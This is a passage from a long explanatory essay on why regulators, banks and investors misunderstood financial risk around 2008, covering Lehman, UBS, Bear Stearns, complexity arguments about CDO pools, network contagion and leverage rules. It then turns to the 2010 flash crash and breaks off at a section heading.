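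Many of these funds had allowed Lehman to reuse their securities as collateral for its own borrowing, a practice called rehypothecation. Suppose a fund leaves $100 million of shares with Lehman, and Lehman pledges them to another lender. If Lehman fails, the fund can't simply take back its shares. Under British law, it becomes an unsecured creditor and has to wait to see how much it will recover. The administration also froze securities that Lehman was only holding in custody. Clients could not trade these securities or easily hedge them, so they remained exposed to a falling market.

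Hedge funds then began to withdraw their securities from similar accounts at other firms. Some of those firms had been using clients' securities to raise money and had not realised that this source could disappear. In the United States, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, lost money on Lehman's short-term debt and could no longer repay investors in full. Institutional investors suspected that other money market funds held the debt of troubled firms, and withdrew money from those too. The funds had to sell assets to repay these investors, which cut off lending to more banks.

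Lehman's basic weakness was that it relied on short-term loans to pay for assets it could not sell quickly. Better records would not have removed that weakness, but they could have helped its clients and trading partners work out how much they stood to lose. Without that information, it made sense for each of them to withdraw from any firm that resembled Lehman.

### Why banks could not add up their exposures

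The Senior Supervisors Group found that many large firms could not add up their exposures across trading partners and business lines. Suppose a bank has lent $200 million to a company, is owed $150 million by it on derivatives, and owns $100 million of its bonds. Three desks record these amounts in three computer systems, perhaps under slightly different names for the company. If each desk has a $250 million limit, all three report being within it, even though the bank could lose $450 million if the company fails. The bank can calculate its total exposure only by matching the records and allowing for any collateral.

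Mergers contributed to the difficulty because a bank that bought another often kept both sets of systems. One firm had two systems for the same business, which duplicated the work. Another had left some products and business lines out of its process for combining data. Firms also gave more money and standing to staff who brought in revenue than to those who monitored risk. Several senior managers admitted that their firm had taken more risk than its board believed.

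In late 2008 the supervisors asked twenty large institutions to compare their practices with 188 recommendations from earlier studies, grouped into 32 topics. The firms finished these self-assessments in the first quarter of 2009. The table shows how the firms rated themselves on six of the topics.

| Topic | Firms fully in line | Firms partly in line |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | 20 | 0 |
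| Internal coordination and communication | 20 | 0 |
| Disclosure of risks | 16 | 3 |
| Concentration of risk | 7 | 13 |
| Range of stress tests | 7 | 13 |
| Monitoring of risk | 6 | 12 |

The supervisors broadly agreed with the order of the ratings but thought they were too favourable. Banks can change a committee's duties in a few months but need years to replace the systems that supply its figures. The supervisors said that failing to invest in those systems could undermine the improvements firms had already made. In a third report, in December 2010, the group still described combining risk data as a challenge. By 2009, however, the industry had already reduced its backlog of unconfirmed derivatives trades.

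### What better-prepared firms did

The supervisors had first looked into these failures in November 2007, when they questioned senior managers at eleven large banks and securities firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared the firms that had coped well through the end of 2007 with those that had not.

Some of the successful firms had identified the danger by mid-2006, while it was still fairly cheap to sell or hedge. Their executives, business heads and risk controllers shared information across the firm and agreed on a plan, instead of leaving each business line to decide for itself. These firms distrusted the rating agencies' opinions of complex securities and employed specialists to assess the underlying loans. When the market seized up, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to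 learn its price.

They also used several measures of risk. Some of their managers looked at total positions both before and after subtracting hedges, and the figure before hedges would have revealed UBS's $50 billion. They could quickly change an assumption, such as the correlation between assets, to see how much the estimated risk depended on it.

Firms that suffered larger losses continued to value super-senior tranches at or near face value even as the mortgages behind them deteriorated. These tranches had no long price history, so some firms' VaR models instead used the volatility of AAA corporate bonds, which had the same rating but were a different kind of security. The supervisors found this reliance on ratings surprising, because the same firms assessed credit risk with much more sophistication in their other businesses.

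Most of the firms told the supervisors that their VaR measures had performed as expected, though many also found weaknesses in the assumptions. Some concluded that VaR needed other measures alongside it because it relied on past data. Before the crisis, however, some had struggled to interest senior managers in stress tests that assumed large falls in prices.

These comparisons are useful but not conclusive. The review covered only eleven firms, chosen partly because their results differed, so it is hard to separate good practice from luck. It also ended before the worst of the crisis. According to the report, dated 6 March 2008, all the firms had obtained adequate funding, but Bear Stearns lost access to its funding the following week.

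### The SEC's voluntary programme

Bear Stearns was one of five investment banks that the SEC oversaw under its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, along with Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers. Until 2004 the SEC had regulated the firms' US brokerage businesses but not their parent companies or many of their other subsidiaries. The programme began that year, after the European Union threatened to restrict US firms unless a regulator supervised the whole group. Firms that accepted this supervision could use their own models to calculate how much capital their brokerage businesses needed.

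Only about thirteen people monitored the firms for the programme, and another office had seven inspectors. The monitors worked in teams of three and relied mostly on meetings, conversations and the firms' financial filings. These figures come from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that a US senator requested after Bear Stearns nearly failed. The SEC had approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its staff had finished inspecting them.

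Bear Stearns met the programme's requirements for capital and for liquidity, the money a firm can raise quickly. The liquidity rule required enough resources to survive at least a year without unsecured loans. In March 2008, lenders refused to make secured loans as well. According to the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, they refused even when Bear Stearns offered securities of government-backed agencies worth more than the loan. Cox said the firm was well capitalised and fell because of a loss of confidence. He may be right, but the rule had not prepared the firm for a loss of confidence that cut off secured loans too.

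The programme set no limit on leverage. Under the standard rules, a brokerage business could meet either a test that kept its debt below 15 times its net capital or one based on what its customers owed. The removal of the debt limit is therefore weak evidence that the 2004 change let the banks borrow more, unless they had been using the first test. The auditors made the narrower criticism that SEC staff knew Bear Stearns had high leverage and did not try to get the firm to reduce it.

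According to the audit, SEC staff knew before Bear Stearns joined the agency's supervision program that the firm's concentration in mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits. They also learned that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgages, that formal reviews of its mortgage models were late, and that the firm was unable or unwilling to update the models as conditions changed. The risk managers worked so closely with the traders that their independence was in doubt. Yet the auditors found no record that staff had discussed with the firm what would happen if the mortgage market lost liquidity while the loans deteriorated.

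Poor information contributed less to this failure than to the one at UBS. The SEC had identified several of the main dangers and could have pressed Bear Stearns to act on them. The SEC Office of Inspector General did not try to establish why the firm collapsed, so its audit cannot show that firmer supervision would have saved it. The auditors noted that the programme might have met its own criteria for success, since none of them directly concerned the failure of a supervised firm or its effect on the financial system. They made 26 recommendations, including that staff should be more sceptical of firms' risk models, and SEC managers accepted 21.

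Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008. He said recent months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. The programme's voluntary nature explains only part of its failure, because the auditors found that staff had often not asked the firms to change. By then the SEC had almost no firms left to supervise under the programme. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover by Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

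## Competing explanations of why nobody understood the system, 2009 to 2014

The SEC did not act on what it knew about Bear Stearns, and senior managers at UBS did not know what their own bank held. Researchers and officials disagreed about the basic cause of such cases. Some thought the products were too hard to check, or that firms were connected in ways nobody could follow. Others argued that buyers and sellers had benefited for a time from not knowing, or that bankers were paid not to look. The disagreement matters because publishing more information would help much more under some of these explanations than under others.

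### How a seller can hide bad loans

Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, a faulty one (a "lemon") is worth nothing, and 20 percent of cars are lemons. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800, so the owner of a working car may refuse to sell. Economists call the $200 gap the lemon cost. CDOs were supposed to reduce this cost, because the seller could keep the junior tranche and sell a senior tranche whose value depended much less on a few bad loans.

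*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2010) showed that this protection can fail when a seller has many pools to fill, even if buyers see the contents of every pool and know how many bad loans to expect.

In a small example of the trick, a seller has nine classes of similar loans, A to I, with two loans in each, and puts them into six pools of three. Each pool backs a product that pays $1 unless two or more of its loans default. Only the seller knows that every loan in classes A, B and C will default. For simplicity, all the others will be repaid.

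| Pool | Honest arrangement | Rigged arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, G | A, B, D |
| 2 | B, E, H | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, F, I | A, C, F |
| 4 | A, E, I | D, G, H |
| 5 | B, F, G | E, H, I |
| 6 | C, D, H | F, G, I |

Both arrangements use the same 18 loans. In the honest one, each pool has one bad loan and all six products pay. In the rigged one, pools 1 to 3 have two bad loans each, so three products fail and the seller keeps the difference.

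A buyer who does not know which classes are bad can still look for a suspicious cluster by checking all 84 possible sets of three classes out of nine. Any three classes are spread over at least four pools in the honest arrangement, but in the rigged one A, B and C appear only in pools 1 to 3 (and G, H and I only in pools 4 to 6), which reveals the rigging. But if 100 of 1,000 classes are bad, there are more than 10¹³⁹ possible sets to check. Shortcuts such as counting how often two classes share a pool would expose crude rigging, but a careful seller makes the cluster too faint for them to detect.

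A faint cluster can still be profitable, because these products fail once defaults pass a set threshold. In the model Arora and colleagues use, even a good loan has a 50 percent chance of default. If a pool of 100 loans contains no lemons, a product that fails when more than 60 of them default has a 1.8 percent chance of failing. Ten lemons raise the expected number of defaults only from 50 to 55, but they raise the chance of failure to about 12 percent.

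### The planted dense subgraph problem

Computer scientists would draw the example as a graph. One row of points stands for N loan classes and another for M products, with a line from each product to each of the D classes in its pool. The buyer must tell which of two methods produced the drawing:

- In the honest method, each product gets D classes at random.
- In the rigged method, the seller secretly picks 2n classes and m products. Each of those m products gets d classes from the secret set and D − d at random, while the other products get all D at random.

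The secret classes and products form a dense subgraph, a part of the drawing with unusually many lines. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can reliably tell the two methods apart if d is close to the square root of D and the secret set is neither too small nor too prominent. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows like a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. They chose the sizes so that the best algorithms then known, from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010), would not find the trap.

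The table shows how this changes the lemon cost for 10,000 loan classes and 1,000 products with 1,000 loans each, where n is the expected number of bad classes. The formulas keep only the largest term, so the results are rough proportions. A binary CDO is the all-or-nothing product from the examples above, whereas an ordinary CDO tranche loses value gradually once defaults pass the threshold.

| What the seller offers | Cost if buyers can detect a trap | Cost if they cannot |
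|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n × N ÷ (M√D) = 0.32n | n × √(N ÷ M) = 3.2n |
| Ordinary CDOs | n × N ÷ (MD) = 0.01n | n × √(N ÷ (MD)) = 0.1n |

Buyers of binary CDOs who cannot detect a trap are worse off than if they had bought the loans directly. For a binary CDO-squared, the cost can reach about half the value of all the loans. For ordinary CDOs, the kind that banks mostly sold, a hidden trap multiplies the cost by ten in this example, but the cost is still only a tenth of what it would be without CDOs.

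This is a strong argument that transparency alone may not protect buyers, but it is weaker as an account of 2008. In the model, buyers know the odds of default for good and bad loans, and the loans default independently. In 2007, buyers had the odds wrong and the loans went bad together. The seller in the model also sells the senior tranches and keeps the junior ones, whereas UBS kept and bought super-senior tranches, which makes little sense if it had hidden the lemons in them. Arora and colleagues concede that their argument would be hard to test empirically, since there is no public record of firms' derivative trades and a buyer might be unable to prove tampering even after the losses.

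### Whether the assumption still holds in late 2026

The argument depends on an unproved assumption, and OpenAI disproved a similar, famous one in October 2026. This was the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how long any program must take to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm solves this family of logic problems but gives nothing new for others, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that finding cliques, groups of points that are all linked to one another, must be slow. Those results have lost their support, but they may still be true.

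The broader question of whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, was also open. Nobody knows a significantly faster way to find a large clique than trying all the groups, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P equals NP would refute the assumption about hidden traps, but a proof that they differ would not confirm it. It would show only that some cases are hard, while the seller needs typical random arrangements to be hard. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* made the same distinction when the result first drew attention.

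The most relevant evidence comes from hidden cliques in random graphs. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no fast algorithm for cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points, and that several broad families of algorithms fail on them. Researchers have linked the difficulty of detecting planted dense subgraphs to this problem. *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (October 2026) describes a related conjecture about dense subgraphs as unrefuted.

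Financial traps are larger than those cliques but less dense. For dense subgraphs in that size range, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives evidence that identifying the members can take an extremely long time. But a buyer only needs to notice that a trap exists, which may be easier. Much of this evidence also relies on showing that one class of algorithms, low-degree polynomials, fails, and *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a paper that disproved a general conjecture about what such failures imply. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved or refuted the assumption, but the refutation of its better-known counterpart is a reason to be less confident in it.

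### Fixing the arrangement in advance

Buyers may not need to search for dense clusters. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes that a regulator, or a seller who wants to attract buyers, should fix which positions go into which pools before the seller assigns any loans. Checking an arbitrary arrangement for a dense cluster may be infeasible, but mathematicians can build arrangements that provably contain none. A buyer then only has to confirm that the seller used the approved arrangement.

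These arrangements are expander graphs, which spread any small set of loans over almost as many products as possible. Suppose each loan counts towards 20 products, and any small set of loans counts towards at least 19 different products per loan. Then at least 18 products per loan contain only one member of the set. Zuckerman proves that the seller's placement of the lemons can then change a tranche's value by at most a tenth of the largest loss the lemons could cause. The proof holds for any tranche, even if the loans depend on shared factors such as the housing market. A random arrangement would be less reliable, because a seller who generated it from, say, a scrambled version of the current time could try many times and keep the most profitable result.

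The design removes only the cost of dishonest placement. If all the loans are bad, their placement makes no difference, and the arrangement passes the test while its buyers lose heavily. The loans of 2006 were worse than earlier ones in almost every category, so an approved arrangement would probably have prevented little of the damage. The design does show that a product can be made easy to check at the design stage even if checking it afterwards is infeasible.

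### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different starting point in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have serious accidents even if everyone does their job, and he called such accidents normal for that reason. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators did not plan and cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can interrupt the sequence. Perrow also thought that systems with both properties were hard to manage, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict drill.

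Bookstaber, who had managed risk at large Wall Street firms, applied the idea to finance in *A Demon of Our Own Design* (2007). New derivatives made the system more complex, and leverage coupled it tightly, because a borrower that suffers losses may have to sell within hours. Portfolio insurance in 1987, the stock funds of August 2007 and the flash crash of 2010 all combined complexity with tight coupling. Bookstaber warned that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding interacting parts, and he recommended simpler products and less borrowing.

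Perrow did not think his theory of normal accidents explained the 2008 crash. In *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), he argued that complexity and coupling had made the damage worse, but that leading bankers and politicians had known they were taking great risks with other people's money. The theory is about failures that occur despite reasonable effort. AIG's managers could have read their own contracts, so the theory fits AIG less well than it fits the stock funds, whose managers could not have learned their competitors' positions.

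### Partners of partners

Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek explained in *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (2013) how healthy banks can start behaving like endangered ones. In their model, each bank has lent to the next in a ring and knows only its own borrower.

Suppose there are twenty banks, each with $4 billion of capital and a $10 billion loan to the next bank. One bank loses $6 billion. It fails and falls $2 billion short on its debt, and its lender absorbs that loss and survives. Any other bank can tell that it is safe by checking only its own borrower. Now suppose that the first loss is $13 billion. The first bank falls $9 billion short, which ruins its lender. The second bank then falls $5 billion short, which ruins the third. The third falls $1 billion short, and the fourth absorbs that loss and survives. The other sixteen banks lose nothing, but a bank can know that it is one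 of them only if it knows the condition of its borrower, its borrower's borrower and the borrower after that.

The safe banks cannot find this out, so they hoard cash and refuse to buy what troubled banks are selling. Prices fall further than the losses themselves would justify. Unlike the other accounts, this explains why the same connections caused no concern in 2005 and panic in 2008. After the losses grew, each bank needed to know much more of the network, even though the network had not become more complicated. The withdrawals from other firms after Lehman's bankruptcy fit this explanation well. However, the ring in the model is far simpler than any real network, and the model does not measure how much of the panic came from this uncertainty.

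Even a regulator with a complete map of the loans might struggle to estimate how many failures a small shock would cause. According to Zuckerman, *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015), by Brett Hemenway and Sanjeev Khanna, proves that this estimate can be computationally intractable. This result, too, concerns the hardest networks, and real ones may be easier to analyze.

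### Simple rules against complex ones

In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued to central bankers at Jackson Hole that regulators might do better with cruder measures if the financial system is too complicated to measure precisely. A dog catches a frisbee without solving equations, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Bank regulation, however, had become more complex. The first Basel agreement of 1988 was 30 pages long, Basel II was 347 and Basel III was 616. A large bank's models might contain several million estimated numbers, many of them based on a few years of data. A model with that many estimates can fit the past closely by treating accidents as patterns, and then predict badly.

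They tested the idea on two measures of a bank's capital. Suppose a bank has $40 of capital and $1,000 of assets. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent whatever the assets are, which makes the bank look quite thinly capitalized. A risk-weighted ratio counts safe assets at less than their full value. If all the assets are AAA tranches with a weight of 20 percent, they count as $200, and the ratio is 20 percent, which makes the same bank look very strong.

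Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of the 37 did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

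The result reversed for about 8,500 US banks, mostly small regional ones, of which 442 failed. Among these, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. Alternatively, they suggested, the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because US banks already had to meet a minimum, which gave them a reason to buy riskier assets.

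To decide between these, they predicted failures among half of the US banks with formulas fitted to samples of the rest, and repeated this 10,000 times. A formula with five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity, fitted past failures best. When they fitted it to only 100 banks, its predictions were worse than assuming the same risk of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks, its predictions were better than that assumption but still worse than those based on liquidity alone. So simple formulas can predict failures better when data are scarce, even among simple banks.

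This supports their general point about overfitting, but it does not rule out the second explanation, which is the more serious threat to their proposal. A measure may predict well only while nobody is trying to satisfy it. Most of the large foreign banks had no leverage limit before the crisis, and once regulators impose one, those banks too can meet it by swapping safe assets for risky ones. The sample of large banks is also small and comes from a single crisis.

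The leverage ratio would at least have made super-senior tranches less attractive to hold. With a 3 percent minimum, UBS would have needed $30 million of capital for each $1 billion of its tranches, regardless of their rating or hedges. At a margin of 0.1 percentage points over the cost of funding, the return on that capital would have been only 3.3 percent a year, and few banks would have wanted $50 billion of such business. But the capital would not have come close to covering the eventual loss.

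Kwak (2012) described the earlier debate over simple and complex rules as mostly a "shouting match over broad principles". Supporters of simple rules thought them easier to monitor and harder to game, while opponents argued that a complicated world needs complicated rules. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on the Dog and the Frisbee*, called Haldane's case for simple rules persuasive. Others took it as a call for less regulation, a reading Haldane rejected. According to Rehm's *U.K.'s Haldane*, he was offering banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reforms. The Basel Committee eventually used both kinds of rules, with a leverage minimum as a backstop to the risk-weighted ones.

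### Opacity that worked until it failed

Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argued that ignorance can be useful in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, a paper they circulated in several versions from 2009 on. A banknote is useful as money because nobody inspects it before accepting it, and safe short-term debt works the same way. It trades easily because neither side has a reason to investigate it, so neither fears that the other knows more.

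For a buyer who would otherwise pay the asking price, the value of investigating is the loss it would avoid:

Value of information = average of (price − payoff), counting only cases in which the payoff is below the price

Suppose a security pays $100 with a probability of 99.9 percent and $50 otherwise. Its fair price is $99.95. Finding out in advance which amount it will pay is worth 0.001 × $49.95, or about 5 cents. If investigating costs 20 cents, nobody does it, and the security sells within minutes.

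Then bad news about house prices raises the chance of the low payoff to 2 percent. The fair price falls only to $99, but information is now worth 0.02 × $49, or 98 cents. Buyers want to investigate, and a seller who needs cash the same day can't wait for them to do so. To make investigation pointless again, the seller would have to cut the price to $60, where information is worth 20 cents. A modest change in risk can therefore stop trade or cause a large discount.

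The theory explains why investors bought AAA tranches without reading the documents, why this was not necessarily foolish, and why the panic was so sudden. Gorton and Andrew Metrick found evidence for it in the repo market, where firms borrow cash against securities. In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), they reported that lenders would lend the full value of securitised debt in early 2007, but little more than half on average by late 2008. *Sizing Up Repo* (2014), by Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov, found that money market funds and similar lenders had provided fairly little repo funding against such securities. The collapse of asset-backed commercial paper, another form of short-term debt, was much larger. This weakens the claim that repo was at the centre of the panic, but investors had also held commercial paper without asking questions.

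The same ignorance lets bad assets accumulate. Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez showed in *Collateral Crises* (2014) that when lenders go a long time without checking collateral, more and more firms with poor collateral can borrow. The economy grows, but the longer this lasts, the more output falls when a small shock makes lenders start checking.

The argument applies best to buyers and sellers who are equally ignorant. UBS's leaders gained nothing from being unaware of their own bank's position, and AIG's ignorance of its collateral terms did not make its contracts easier to trade.

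### Bad incentives or mistaken beliefs

The most popular explanation was that people in finance had a financial incentive not to look. The upward adjustments that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings support it, as do the first-day profits that MacKenzie and Spears described and the money that executives kept. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives of Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those of Lehman about $1 billion.

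Pay alone does not show what these people believed. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. Those executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crash, and lost a great deal of money.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong used home purchases to study beliefs further down the hierarchy. They compared 400 people who worked in securitisation, mostly as mid-level managers, and had registered for an industry conference in 2006 with 400 lawyers and 400 analysts who followed companies outside housing. A manager who knew that the mortgages were bad and expected a crash should have sold a home, or at least avoided buying another. The securitisation managers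 did neither from 2004 to 2006. Some groups of managers were especially likely to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, and their own housing investments did poorly.

The study is good evidence against the idea that many insiders secretly knew about the bubble. It does not show that everyone was innocent, because it covers average mid-level managers, not the few people who set lending standards or rated CDOs. Someone could also believe that house prices would rise and still know that a particular loan application was false.

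Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists in the Federal Reserve system, went further in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). They argued that well-informed insiders had not deceived outsiders. Securitisation was decades old, investors had detailed data on the loans, and the firms closest to the mortgage market lost the most. Their strongest evidence is a Lehman Brothers research report from August 2005, in which analysts estimated that subprime pools would lose about 6 percent in the central forecast and 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. The analysts understood quite well what falling prices would do, but they called that case a "meltdown" and gave it a 5 percent chance. The actual fall in prices was about twice as large.

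The data were worse than Foote, Gerardi and Willen suggest, because many records left out second mortgages or proof of income. Their argument also does little to explain the rating of CDOs. As they stress, the AAA tranches of CDOs did far worse than ordinary AAA mortgage securities.

Beliefs and incentives are also hard to separate, since people tend to believe what they profit from believing. Roland Bénabou showed in *Groupthink* (2013) how members of an organisation can rationally avoid bad news when their fate depends on colleagues who are also ignoring it. The evidence for honest error is stronger on house prices, because many insiders bet their own money on a continued rise. Incentives explain more about loan screening and ratings, such as the CPDO grades that Moody's kept after finding its coding error.

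### What disclosure could achieve

Publishing the contents of every pool would achieve little on the computational account, because the buyers in its model already see them. A rule about how sellers may build the pools would help more. In Dang, Gorton and Holmström's theory, detailed disclosure can make matters worse. It gives some traders a reason to study debt that was previously accepted like cash, and in a panic it can direct a run at the weakest bank. In nineteenth-century American panics, the banks' clearing houses stopped publishing figures for individual banks and gave only totals for the group.

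Caballero and Simsek's model implies the opposite for a panic that has already begun. Sixteen of the twenty banks in the ring would resume trading if they had proof that they were safe. In May 2009, US regulators published the results of stress tests on the 19 largest bank holding companies and named ten that together needed another $74.6 billion of capital. Investors did not run on those ten, and the markets calmed down. The government had also promised to supply any capital that the banks could not raise, so disclosure was not the only cause of the calm, and it might have backfired without that promise.

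If bad incentives were the main problem, a report helps only when it reaches someone who gains from acting on it. What SEC staff knew about Bear Stearns, for example, made no difference. If mistaken beliefs were the problem, more data on each loan would have changed few minds before 2007. A table showing the losses if house prices fell would have been more useful, but Lehman produced one in 2005 and kept buying mortgages.

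## Flash crashes, runaway trading software and the rules that followed, 2010 to 2026

Disclosure can help only people who have time to use it. When trading programs failed in 2010, 2012 and 2022, the people responsible had only minutes to respond. These failures did far less economic damage than the mortgage crisis, but regulators' almost step-by-step reconstructions show which safeguards worked, which did not, and why.

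### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. On 6 May 2010, investors were already uneasy about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share holdings against a fall.

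The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a sale within the year before the crash, the firm had used manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. This time, selling that many took about twenty minutes. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, established this in a joint report that did not name the firm.

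A person selling by hand would probably slow down when buyers became scarce, but this program could speed up, because volume often rises in a panic. Suppose fast trading firms hold 1,000 contracts that they do not want to keep, and trade them among themselves ten times in a minute. That adds 10,000 contracts to the volume, so the program sells 900 more in the next minute, although nobody has bought the contracts to keep.

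According to the joint report, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales but soon tried to resell the contracts. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

Other traders could not easily tell how few buyers remained. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, explained in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the number of buy orders within about 0.1 percent of the current price stayed stable for most of the day. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices narrow, which usually indicates a healthy market. But buy orders at all prices fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some five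 minutes later. The exchange published orders for only ten price steps on either side of the last trade, or about 0.25 percent, so traders could not see much of this decline.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent at the time. Traders can enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

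### Trades at a penny

Arbitrageurs had been buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which spread the fall to the stock market. The Dow dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. Individual shares traded at their worst prices after the futures had started to recover.

Berman's team asked the firms that normally buy and sell shares all day why they had stopped. Prices were moving so fast that the firms had reached their own limits on losses or positions, or suspected that their data were wrong. They could not trade safely on wrong data, and many did not want to trade even if the data were right. Each firm's decision was prudent, but together these decisions removed most of the buyers. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, were down 23 percent at one point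 and 36 percent a minute later, then rose more than 25 percent in five minutes. Berman was struck that nobody had put up about $25 million to buy shares at the 23 percent discount.

Some sell orders were filled at prices nobody had meant to trade at, because no other bids were left. Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, and some that did not want to trade complied by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. The SEC (2010) effectively banned these "stub quotes" in November and said they accounted for a significant share of the trades at extreme prices.

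Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which spared people whose automatic sell orders had gone through at absurd prices, but also meant that a firm willing to buy in a panic could not be sure of keeping its purchases.

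### Almost five months to explain it

The regulators issued preliminary findings on 18 May and the full joint report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so the CFTC could assemble its records in a few weeks. A dedicated SEC team needed three months to do the same for shares, because every exchange stored its orders in its own format. Even matching a trade to the price quoted at that moment was difficult.

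Meanwhile, more than twenty SEC staff interviewed market makers, brokers, funds and exchanges, sometimes holding three or four long interviews a day. Berman had expected to hear mainly about differences between the exchanges' rules, such as the trading limits that the New York Stock Exchange applied on its own. Most firms said these differences had not stopped them from trading.

The finished database showed that buyers had disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from the stock market. It showed the markets at one-minute intervals, although many firms traded in thousandths of a second, because exchange staff warned that a more exact reconstruction was impossible. The SEC therefore could not have said with confidence until August which market had failed first.

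### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They wanted to know whether the firms that usually stand between buyers and sellers had behaved differently during the crash. An account counted as such an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it met three tests:

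- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of its trading volume.
- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5 percent of its volume from where it ended.

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day, for example, had to end the day within 500 contracts of where it began and usually stay within about 50 of its final position. Kirilenko and colleagues labelled the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

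The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess. Shortly before the five-second pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further.

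Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each second's change in these firms' holdings with price changes in the same second and the previous twenty. On normal days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, within a few seconds. This pattern did not change detectably while prices collapsed, though the market makers' pattern did. The fast programs apparently traded as they did every day, and on a normal day that looked like a ready supply of buyers and sellers. The supply did not grow with the selling, because these firms had never held large positions.

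The joint report drew on an early version of the study, so the study does not independently confirm the official account. Berman reported similar findings for 17 fast-trading firms in the stock market. These firms had not started the wave of selling, but they sold as it grew and traded much less after 2:45 p.m.

### Sarao and the dispute over the cause

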